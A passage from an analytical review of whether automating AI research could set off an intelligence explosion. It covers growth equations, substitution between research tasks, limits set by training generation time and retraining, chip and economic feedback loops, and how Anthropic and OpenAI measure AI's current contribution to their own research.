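The 20-fold limit also assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks. If researchers can partly make up for a shortage of human work by doing more of what AI is good at, the limit is higher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a general formula for it:

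maximum speed-up of research effort = (share of tasks only people can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. With a human share of 5 percent, the limit is 20-fold if σ is 0, 400-fold if it is 0.5, and more than 2,000-fold if it is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. This value comes from a model of how AI will affect the whole economy, because nobody has measured σ for AI research. The limit could therefore be anywhere from severe to barely noticeable.

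### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, built his model to fix a flaw in the standard growth equation. If research depends only on the total amount of labour, then enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This is hard to believe, as is the idea that enough copies of a mediocre AI system would do better research than he does.

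He therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much research AI produces with a given amount of computing on the tasks it can already do. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency, which is not how most people use the word. With human researchers and chips fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

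Efficiency alone isn't enough because, as in the 100-day example, the tasks left to humans end up limiting the speed of progress. It is less obvious why capability alone isn't enough. A company might have 1,000 human researchers and enough computing for AI to do the work of 4,000 more. Its AI could learn to do every remaining task, but the company would still have only 5,000 researchers' worth of labour, spread over more tasks. For the workforce to keep growing, AI has to need less and less computing to do the same work.

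Each condition is a version of r > 1. Efficiency and the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research must each double at least once for every doubling of cumulative research effort. Tadepalli compares recent growth rates to see whether this is happening.

He averages four estimates of efficiency improvement and gets about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency is improving only slightly faster than research labour is growing, which gives a return of 1.07.

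For capability, he uses the *time horizon* measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software rather than more computing. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. This gives a return of 3.45, far above what is necessary.

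He then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range of each input.

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 percent |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 percent |
| Both | – | – | 49 percent |

The 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of the draws. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than knowing all the other inputs together would.

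The efficiency figure is so close to 1 partly because Tadepalli averages very different estimates. The fastest, based on the falling cost of running openly available models on graduate-level science questions, is a 3.2-fold improvement a year and would give a return of about 1.36. The slowest, which he takes from Gundlach and colleagues, covers only the part of algorithmic progress that doesn't depend on scale. It is about 9 percent a year and would give a return of about 0.1. That is probably too pessimistic for a company with many chips, which could also benefit from new methods that work best at scale.

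The capability figure is less reliable than it looks. The estimate that each doubling automates 60 percent of the remaining work relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli had counted every task longer than one hour, the estimate would have been about 30 percent. If research tasks were also strict complements, the capability return would drop from 3.45 to roughly 0.5.

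The model also assumes that AI masters shorter tasks before longer ones. But deciding which line of research to abandon might take an experienced person only an hour and still be among the last things that AI does well. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they probably include few decisions of this kind.

Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, an explosion could fail even when both of his conditions are met. On the other hand, his model never has AI take over all research tasks, and it treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as only more efficient. Someone who expects full automation soon, or superhuman research judgement, would think his model too cautious.

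### Data and narrow acceleration

AI systems have learned mostly from text on the internet and from examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Experts may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

Coding and mathematics offer a way around a shortage of human-written training data. A model can attempt a problem many times, a computer can check each attempt, and the model can learn from the ones that succeed, so more computing produces more training data. Much of AI research works in a similar way, because an AI agent can change training code, run it and measure whether it got faster.

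In biology, checking an idea may mean growing cells or running a clinical trial, which is slow, expensive and often inconclusive. A company running a million automated biologists would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

People disagree about how much AI progress depends on data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really better data. Developers seem able to make some of these improvements only once, such as filtering bad text out of the training set. But AI systems might be able to help build the exercises their successors practise on, in which case the supply of data could grow with the loop. Cunningham and colleagues also cite more optimistic work, which concludes that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data.

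Even in AI research, some improvements are much easier to check than others. Testing whether a new architecture is better, for example, takes far more resources than testing whether a model runs faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that use the same amount of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts the total computing needed almost in half, but improving it further saves very little. Some processes also have a limit on how efficient they can become. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

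The acceleration might also stay confined to work that AI can easily check. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could become far better than people at optimising code while its ability to run a business or develop a drug improved at the usual pace. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration in every field. They imagine AI solving old problems in mathematics and making breakthroughs in computational chemistry while progress in messier fields remains slow.

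Narrow progress would give society more time to respond, as Chan and colleagues point out, and it would weaken the argument that fast progress leads to domination. It could still be harmful, because they name cyber operations, along with mathematics, as a field where AI could become superhuman long before it does so generally.

Acceleration that begins in a narrow set of fields might spread to others. An AI trying only to improve its benchmark scores could discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would help it in fields where data are scarce.

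### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad disputes the hypothesis that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than human intelligence. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of his paper, he gives five reasons to doubt it and argues that the leading philosophical defences don't overcome them.

He first argues that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that growth will accelerate over a long period. The claim is extraordinary, so we should think it very unlikely until they provide extraordinary evidence. This is a fair response to the hypothesis he describes, but it has less force against the claim that there could be a short burst of progress. Still, the evidence for such a burst is not extraordinary, since estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

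Good ideas do become harder to find, as Thorstad argues next. The growth equation already accounts for this, and progress can still speed up if r is above 1.

His objection from bottlenecks is the strongest of the five. Improving most parts of a process helps little if one essential part stays slow, and several parts of AI research might. If σ between researchers and computing really is close to zero, this bottleneck alone would prevent a software-driven explosion. If the slow part is instead a small and shrinking share of human work, progress could become many times faster before the bottleneck mattered.

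He also appeals to physical limits, such as how small chip components can get and how much energy chips need. These limits guarantee that growth will stop eventually but give little indication of when. A software-driven explosion would run on existing chips, so it could go a long way before the difficulty of making better ones slowed it.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources that go into it. There is decent evidence for something like this. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies that each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

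But a point on this index is an arbitrary unit of intelligence, and the loop depends on how much more research a higher-scoring system can do. If 15 extra points made a system ten times as productive, software ten times as efficient would yield ten times as much research labour, and the loop would work as the growth equation assumes.

Thorstad is right that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom did not show that growth would be fast enough, and right to ask for evidence. But his reasons for thinking the hypothesis very unlikely don't apply to the more modest kind of explosion. Ruling that out with the same confidence would require a bottleneck that we know will limit growth. The best candidate is compute for experiments, and the main evidence that it will limit growth is 27 observations and a press report about OpenAI's spending.

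## How steep the growth could become and what would end it

If neither a shortage of computing nor leftover human work holds back the loop, the growth curve in the accelerating example from Chan and colleagues becomes vertical about 19 months after full automation. Software quality can't become infinite, so something has to slow the growth before then. Ord works out the conditions under which a growth curve becomes vertical, and argues that the time it takes to build each new AI system could prevent this long before AI reached any limit on intelligence.

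### Growth that is faster than exponential

With the number of chips fixed, the growth equation reduces to:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here k is a constant and p = 1 + λ − β is the *growth exponent*. (Ord writes r for this exponent, but r already stands for the returns to research effort.) p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1.

If p is 1, growth is exponential, so software quality rises by the same percentage every month. If p is above 1, as in Chan and colleagues' example (1.39), the curve becomes vertical at a definite date.

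In this equation, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a vertical line. Ord shows that this comes from the form of the equation, which assumes that progress depends on a fixed power of A. He replaces the power with an arbitrary function:

dA/dt = f(A)

At quality A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the time needed to reach infinity:

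t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, the curve becomes vertical at t*. If it is infinite, A can grow without limit but is finite at every date. In both cases f must stay positive, because otherwise progress stops. For example, if f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral is 1, so the curve becomes vertical after one unit of time. If f(A) = A, the integral is infinite and growth is exponential.

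Ord's most interesting case lies between these two:

dA/dt = A × log A

The percentage growth rate is now log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral is still infinite, so the curve never becomes vertical. A squares itself at regular intervals. If it rises from 10 to 100 in the first year, it reaches 10,000 after two years, 100 million after three and 10 million billion after four.

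This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became more productive in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, because they picked up a few ideas from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation to equations whose curves become vertical because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits that the case is narrow. Duplicated effort, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily slow growth to exponential or below.

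The distinction makes measurements harder to interpret. If a company's systems improved by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten points, the curve would never become vertical, even though it might look as if it would. Whether a curve becomes vertical depends on f(A) at all higher values of A, which nobody can measure in advance. Ord therefore regards a measured r above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 as only limited evidence against it.

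### The time needed to build a successor

The equations so far assume that an improvement speeds up research as soon as somebody finds it. In practice, a company has to put the improvement into a new system before that system can help find the next improvement. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the *generation time*.

If the generation time has a lower limit, the curve can't become vertical. With a limit of one month, for example, AI can go around the loop at most 24 times in two years. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total gain is finite, though it could still be enormous. If f(A) = A², the curve becomes vertical when improvements take effect at once, but with a fixed generation time, A is roughly squared each generation.

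The curve becomes vertical only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. If the first generation takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3 and so on, they total 24 months. If the nth generation instead takes 12/n months, giving 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on, the total grows without limit and the curve never becomes vertical. The size of the gains matters little. Ord proves that, once the generation times have a finite total, the curve becomes vertical as long as the gains add up to more than any finite amount, which they would even if each generation added only one unit.

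Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If every generation takes three months but each improves on its predecessor by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time shrinks towards zero even though the generation time doesn't change. Growth accelerates whenever the doubling time falls, but the curve becomes vertical only if the generation time also falls towards zero.

Chan and colleagues' example runs into this problem by its third doubling of software quality, which begins less than eight months after full automation. That doubling takes 2.6 months, whereas Forethought reported in 2025 that training a frontier system took about three months. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks.

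The table gives a rough calculation of how much this could matter, using the same exponents and starting speed. It is arithmetic on Chan and colleagues' numbers rather than a published result. In one column, every improvement helps immediately. In the other, the company replaces its automated researchers every three months with new ones that incorporate everything found so far.

| Months since full automation | Rise in software quality if improvements help at once | Rise with new researchers every three months |
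|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 12 | 13-fold | 5-fold |
| 18 | about 1,900-fold | 18-fold |
| 24 | past the vertical point | about 107-fold |
| 30 | – | about 1,900-fold |

If each generation takes three months, the 1,900-fold gain arrives a year later and growth never becomes vertical. But progress still accelerates, with the first generation 1.4 times as good as the starting system and the tenth five times as good as the ninth. The calculation overstates progress because a real training run would miss many of the discoveries made after it started. It could also understate it, because a company might shorten its training runs or find improvements that don't require a new run.

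### Ways round retraining

A company can use a gain in training efficiency to train an equally good AI system in less time, rather than to train a more capable one. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, uses this trade-off to estimate how much retraining would slow the loop.

The calculation starts from an estimate that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten. To double the overall pace, a company must also halve the length of its training runs, so it uses one more doubling to make training faster instead of making AI more capable. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes only about 20 percent longer.

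Retraining causes a larger delay if progress would otherwise accelerate quickly. In Chan and colleagues' example, the pace of progress doubles about every 2.6 software doublings without retraining. Retraining raises that to 3.6, which moves the vertical point from about 19 months to about 25. In the most extreme case that Forethought considers, retraining raises the number of software doublings needed from one to two.

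Forethought also built a spreadsheet model that gives a much longer delay. The model begins when a company has just trained an AI that can do all AI research, and software progress is already about ten times as fast as today. The company then uses half of its computing power to find better algorithms and the other half to retrain the AI. The table shows how many months pass before the model's growth curve becomes vertical.

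| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, after a 30-day first run | With retraining, after a 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

(The last row also assumes a faster start, with a first doubling in about half a month instead of 1.1 to 1.4 months.)

In the 100-day model, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, because automation arrives suddenly while training still takes over three months. The 20 percent estimate is lower because it assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. Gradual automation would therefore reduce the delay from retraining, but it would also give people more time to see the explosion coming.

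Both of Forethought's calculations still reach a point where growth becomes vertical, because they let retraining become faster without limit. The spreadsheet model also treats retraining as continuous, so the AI benefits from each bit of training immediately rather than when a run finishes. Forethought knows that infinitely fast growth is unrealistic, but the months in the table still depend on these assumptions. If every training run took at least, say, two weeks, the curve would never become vertical, however good the algorithms became.

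Some improvements don't require a new training run. A company can give an existing model better instructions and tools, fine-tune it on new examples, or make it cheaper to run. Forethought thinks large gains of this kind could allow an explosion in under ten months even if training runs stayed long.

Ord is more doubtful about the fastest of these loops. An AI agent might redesign the software around its model, such as its instructions and tools, within seconds. But he expects the gains from this to run out soon if the model itself doesn't change, because this software is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Designing a better main training run takes months. A company would probably make quick changes between training runs and bigger jumps after them. It is unclear how much progress the quick changes could produce, and this matters more for the speed of an explosion than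 whether the mathematical curve becomes vertical. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about timing with a different model. It compares how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. If the feedback is stronger, its effects grow from one development cycle to the next. Once research is very fast, the length of the cycle limits the acceleration, and growing difficulty can later end it.

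In the same model, an industry with several companies can accelerate even if no company could do so alone. Suppose that each improvement at any of three companies leads to 0.7 further improvements of the same size there, and to 0.2 at each of the two rivals that learn about it. One company's feedback would die out on its own, because 0.7 is less than 1, but the three together get 1.1 new improvements from each old one, so the feedback grows. An explosion that worked this way would depend on ideas spreading between companies, and a leader that kept its discoveries secret could lose the acceleration.

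### Where software gains would run out

A limit on generation time could change the shape of growth without stopping it. Ord thinks it plausible that each generation of AI would improve on the last by a roughly fixed percentage. If that figure were 30 percent and each generation took a year to build, AI would improve by 30 percent a year. If automation cut the generation time to one month, AI would improve about 23-fold a year.

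Growth would be faster than exponential while the generation time was falling. Once the generation time could fall no further, growth would become exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Eventually the improvements would get smaller and the curve would flatten. Growth would never become vertical, but it could easily count as an intelligence explosion. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

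He lists several things that could eventually make growth level off. The most distant is a limit on intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and some chaotic systems would remain impossible to predict. But progress could stop much earlier. Neural networks might be far worse than the best possible way to use the same chips, and AI might never discover that better method. Training data might lack information that people rarely write down, or a flaw in the first system might hold back all its successors.

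These possibilities matter for the claim about power. If different starting systems or methods can get stuck at different levels, the first company to finish its intelligence explosion might end up behind a slower rival that started with a better system or method. People sometimes assume instead that any intelligence explosion would produce something close to a perfect mind.

Nobody knows how far software could improve on a fixed number of chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that, after AI automates AI research, software efficiency could still rise by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16 before reaching effective limits. It equates this with 6 to 16 years of AI progress, because the *effective compute* for training AI (the amount of computing multiplied by software efficiency) has recently grown about tenfold a year. This range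 is an input to Forethought's simulations, so their results can't confirm it. If software could improve only 100-fold, the same conversion would give two years of progress.

In Chan and colleagues' example, a million-fold gain comes less than three days before the vertical point, so raising the limit from a million-fold to 10^16-fold would lengthen the explosion by less than three days. This is another sign that the model must fail earlier. If each generation took months instead, the limit would matter much more for how long rapid progress lasted.

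Software efficiency is also an incomplete measure of what an AI can do. Ord calls the standard model an "efficiency explosion" because it describes growth in the amount of AI labour but not how AI becomes more intelligent. The model could therefore underestimate growth, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent whenever that helped more than improving efficiency. But efficiency could also improve much faster than ability in tasks that are hard to score.

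Some measures of ability can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If we measure an AI by how long it works between mistakes, the measure becomes infinite when the AI stops making them, although its accuracy has only reached 100 percent. METR's time horizon reflects the length of the tasks an AI can complete. It could also, in principle, become infinite for the kinds of computer work in METR's tests while the AI remained worse than people at being creative or at learning from a few examples.

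### Chips and the wider economy

If software progress reached a ceiling or was limited by a shortage of computing power for experiments, AI could still help to make better chips and more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, distinguishes explosions driven by improvements in software alone, in software and chip technology, and in software, chip technology and chip production.

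These loops start more slowly because they run through factories. One runs through new manufacturing technology, and Ord estimates that it takes decades when that technology is a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the smallest features on today's chips. AI might shorten that time a lot, but it would still have to build and test physical equipment.

Yet the slower loops may be more likely to keep accelerating. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, the chip technology loop about 65 percent, and the chip production loop about 80 percent. It puts the chance higher still when all three work together. These numbers rest on qualitative arguments, so they are best read as informed guesses. Their order makes sense, though, because past hardware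 research had high returns, and a company can build another factory from an existing design without a new discovery. More chips would also relieve the shortage of computing for experiments.

The widest loop includes the whole economy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, starts from the fact that many people can use the same idea at once. With unchanged technology, doubling the number of workers and machines can roughly double output. If some of the extra workers do research, they also improve technology for everyone, so output more than doubles.

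Economies today can't exploit this fully because they can't use their output to make more workers. For most of history they could, in a sense, because more food allowed the population to grow. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that, over the very long run, the growth rate of population and the economy rose roughly in proportion to the size of the population. If AI could do human work, a company could once again turn output into labour by buying chips and running more AI on them. The review argues that in the standard models this would generally lead to explosive growth, even though ideas get harder to find.

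*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the software, hardware and economic loops in one model. Better software can help to design better chips, better chips make software research more productive, and the extra output pays for more of both. Growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. A loop too weak to produce explosive growth alone can therefore still contribute to it.

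*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their column about the paper, explains that the condition depends on three things: how much of the economy's income goes to labour, how quickly returns diminish in each area of technology, and what share of tasks AI does in each sector. If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, 13 percent would be enough for explosive growth. Automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating tasks in hardware research has several times the effect of automating the same share of tasks in ordinary production, because returns to hardware research have diminished relatively slowly.

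Their best-known result comes from a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. If AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors, the model's growth curve becomes vertical within six years. Five percent is below the 13 percent threshold, but fully automating software research makes up the difference.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that more of either people or AI can always make up for a shortage of the other. In the version of the model behind the 13 percent threshold and the six-year result, if an industry uses only labour and AI does 5 percent of its tasks, every doubling of AI labour raises output by about 3.5 percent, no matter how much AI the industry already uses. A million times as much AI labour would double output, even though people would still do the other 95 percent of the tasks no faster. If every product required all the tasks,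 the extra AI would add almost nothing.

History also gives some reason for doubt. Machines have taken over far more than 13 percent of the work people did two centuries ago, most obviously in farming, yet growth has not exploded. This may be because the tasks people still do have kept limiting the whole economy.

Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but when they add them to the model, growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to outweigh the slowdown from those that remain. A fixed 5 percent would no longer be enough. They also warn that an economy only slightly above the threshold could take many decades to reach the steep part of the curve, so passing the threshold is a poor guide to speed. The six-year result shows that an explosion through the whole economy could be quick under favourable assumptions, but it is weak evidence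 about when one would happen. The model's date for infinite output also leaves out the time needed to build factories and power stations, which would have to shrink towards zero for the curve to become vertical.

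## How much AI speeds up AI research now

Most of the models so far start from the point when AI can do all of AI research. AI can't do that yet, but it already does a good deal of the work, and its help might be enough to keep progress accelerating before automation is complete. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively conclude that it isn't enough yet, using a calculation short enough to redo by hand.

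### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three factors. Progress can sustain its own acceleration if the result is above 1:

returns to research effort × research effort gained per point of capability × points gained from better software > 1

The first factor is r, which they set at 1 because they estimate that software quality and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. Research effort includes staff, experiment compute and the compute used to run AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending.

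They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where ten times the training compute goes with about 15 more points, and they assume that a tenfold improvement in software goes with the same gain. The third factor is therefore about 6.5, the number of points for a 2.7-fold improvement (the natural unit for continuous growth).

They have almost no evidence for the middle factor, so they calculate how large it would need to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each extra point has to add about 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

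They then roughly estimate how much each point has actually raised productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive at all. In April 2026, Anthropic published a survey in which its staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent.

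With that figure, the three factors multiply to about 0.56. If software quality doubled, research effort would rise by about 48 percent, but research effort would have to double to keep progress at the same pace.

### How easily the answer changes

Cunningham and colleagues stress how uncertain their inputs are. They also cite a newer estimate that software quality improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold, if you count improvements made after the main training run. The table shows how this and other changes would affect the result. The first row comes from their paper. The others are simple arithmetic on figures they cite or, in the last two rows, on an assumption about timing.

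| Assumption | Research effort gained per point | Gain needed | Self-sustaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 9% | 15% | No |
| Software quality improves tenfold a year | 9% | 7% | Yes |
| Staff account for a third of research effort | 3% | 15% | No |
| Tenfold a year, and staff account for a third | 3% | 7% | No |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 17% | 15% | Yes |
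| Gain in the last 8 points, and staff account for a third | 6% | 15% | No |

Tenfold progress from the same research effort would make r about 2.1 instead of 1, which halves the threshold and reverses the conclusion. But this estimate is hard to reconcile with the other numbers, because it implies that better software alone would add 15 points a year. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by only 14 points a year since September 2024, and some of that rise must have come from larger training runs.

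The 7 percent threshold is probably too low, judging by a check that doesn't require knowing how fast software improves. Companies currently triple their research effort each year, mostly by hiring people and buying chips. For the loop to replace that growth, the points that better software adds in a year would have to triple research effort by themselves. Each point would need to add about 8 percent if software were responsible for all 14 points, or about 16 percent if it were responsible for half of them.

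The 9 percent figure is probably too high, because it is calculated as if total research effort rose as much as people's productivity. A researcher who works four times as fast still has the same number of chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues point this out but don't adjust for it. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If researchers' work has the same weight in research effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent a point. To reach even the 7 percent threshold, staff would then have to be about 34 times as productive as before Claude Code, rather than four times.

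The timing of the gain is harder to dismiss, because an average over 16 points hides any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think each point is becoming more valuable, and note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain came in the second half of the period, the latest points were worth more than 15 percent each, before allowing for experiment compute.

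Both "yes" rows depend on the full fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate, so the evidence favours "not yet". Chan and colleagues agree, and add that newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold. Their opinion is not independent, because they cite this same calculation.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a method that doesn't rely on surveys. Older research on how far extra computing can make up for a weaker model implies that one point on the index is worth having 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. The gain in total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. For total effort to rise by 15 percent, that share would have to be about half of all research spending if a point is worth 30 percent more AI researchers, and slightly more than all of it if a point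 is worth 15 percent more.

No company publishes the share of its research compute that goes to internal coding agents, but OpenAI has given some hints. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that this share had grown 100-fold in six months. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. Researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000 a day, or about $1.75 million a year. Experiments also take a great deal of computing, so the share could still be well below half.

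### What the laboratories report

The most widely quoted figure is the share of code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic this share rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent of approved code in May 2026. The rise shows that engineers have changed how they work, but the share is a poor measure of speed. If an engineer spends all day describing, checking and correcting code that an AI writes, the AI's share is 100 percent even if the work takes as long as before.

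The amount of code is a little more informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put a similar figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. His result assumes that code is as useful as it was before 2025 and no wordier. If AI takes four lines to do what an engineer did in one, an eightfold increase in code is only a twofold increase in working software. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

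More code also creates more work for the people who check it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, just as the work left to people sets the pace in the 100-day project.

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

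Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The index is compatible with very different speedups because the 26 percent doesn't measure how much time people save, so it can't be read as the fraction of the job that AI has taken over. If people now spend no time on the work that Claude leads and as much as before on everything else, they get through projects only about 1.35 times as fast. If collaboration also halves the time they spend on another 64 percent of the work, they get through projects about 2.4 times as fast.

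The index also relies on judgement, because a person or an AI has to decide who led each task from Slack messages and other internal Anthropic records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. The rise from under 1 percent is so steep that it probably reflects a real change, but it isn't a sound basis for predicting when the index will reach 100.

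OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't set a success rate, so a system could meet it while failing many of these tasks.

OpenAI's more detailed figures show both how much its researchers use agents and how much help the agents need:

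- By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June their total had been lower than the human total.
- People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.
- High-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.
- Each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot.

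An eight-hour agent run may not be worth a researcher's day. If it were, OpenAI would have about four times as much research labour as its staff provide. If it were worth a tenth of a day, agents would add only 31 percent to the staff's labour. The success figures also need caution, because an AI classifier judged the outcomes and OpenAI left out cases where the classifier was uncertain.

OpenAI acknowledges that its people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of activity. But it thinks agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research.

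### From faster researchers to faster progress

Self-reported productivity gains vary widely and tend to be too high. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 METR survey in which technical workers said AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, compared with about four times in Anthropic's survey. METR's 2025 study of experienced open-source developers found that AI made them less productive, but it used much older systems, so we can't infer from it whether today's agents help.

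Even with an accurate estimate of researchers' productivity, we wouldn't know how much faster AI is improving. Anthropic estimated that the productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times as large as the one it observed to double overall progress. So by its own account, progress was nowhere near twice as fast as it would have been without AI. If the observed gain was fourfold, doubling progress would take a gain of about 40-fold.

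Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that the fourfold gain is real. It also argues that doubling the pace of progress would take far less than a 40-fold gain, and guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough. It reads the AI Futures Project's forecasting model as putting the figure at about eight.

The next table shows roughly how much this disagreement matters. It assumes that equal percentage gains in productivity always produce equal percentage gains in progress, a simplification that none of these groups proposed.

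| Productivity gain needed to double progress | Speed of progress if researchers are twice as productive | Speed of progress if they are four times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 40-fold | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 8-fold | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 5-fold | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |

A speed-up of 1.8 times would fit a year of progress into less than seven months, but it would require both the highest estimate of the productivity gain and the most optimistic view of how much that gain speeds up progress. A twofold productivity gain, which is more plausible, would make progress 10 to 35 percent faster.

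A small speed-up would be hard to see in benchmark results. Epoch AI describes the index's 14-point annual rise since September 2024 as linear. If software provides half of that rise and AI makes software progress 30 percent faster, the index would gain about two extra points a year, while the range of uncertainty around a single model's score is typically three to five points wide. The linear trend is decent evidence that AI hasn't already made progress several times faster, but it doesn't rule out a modest speed-up.

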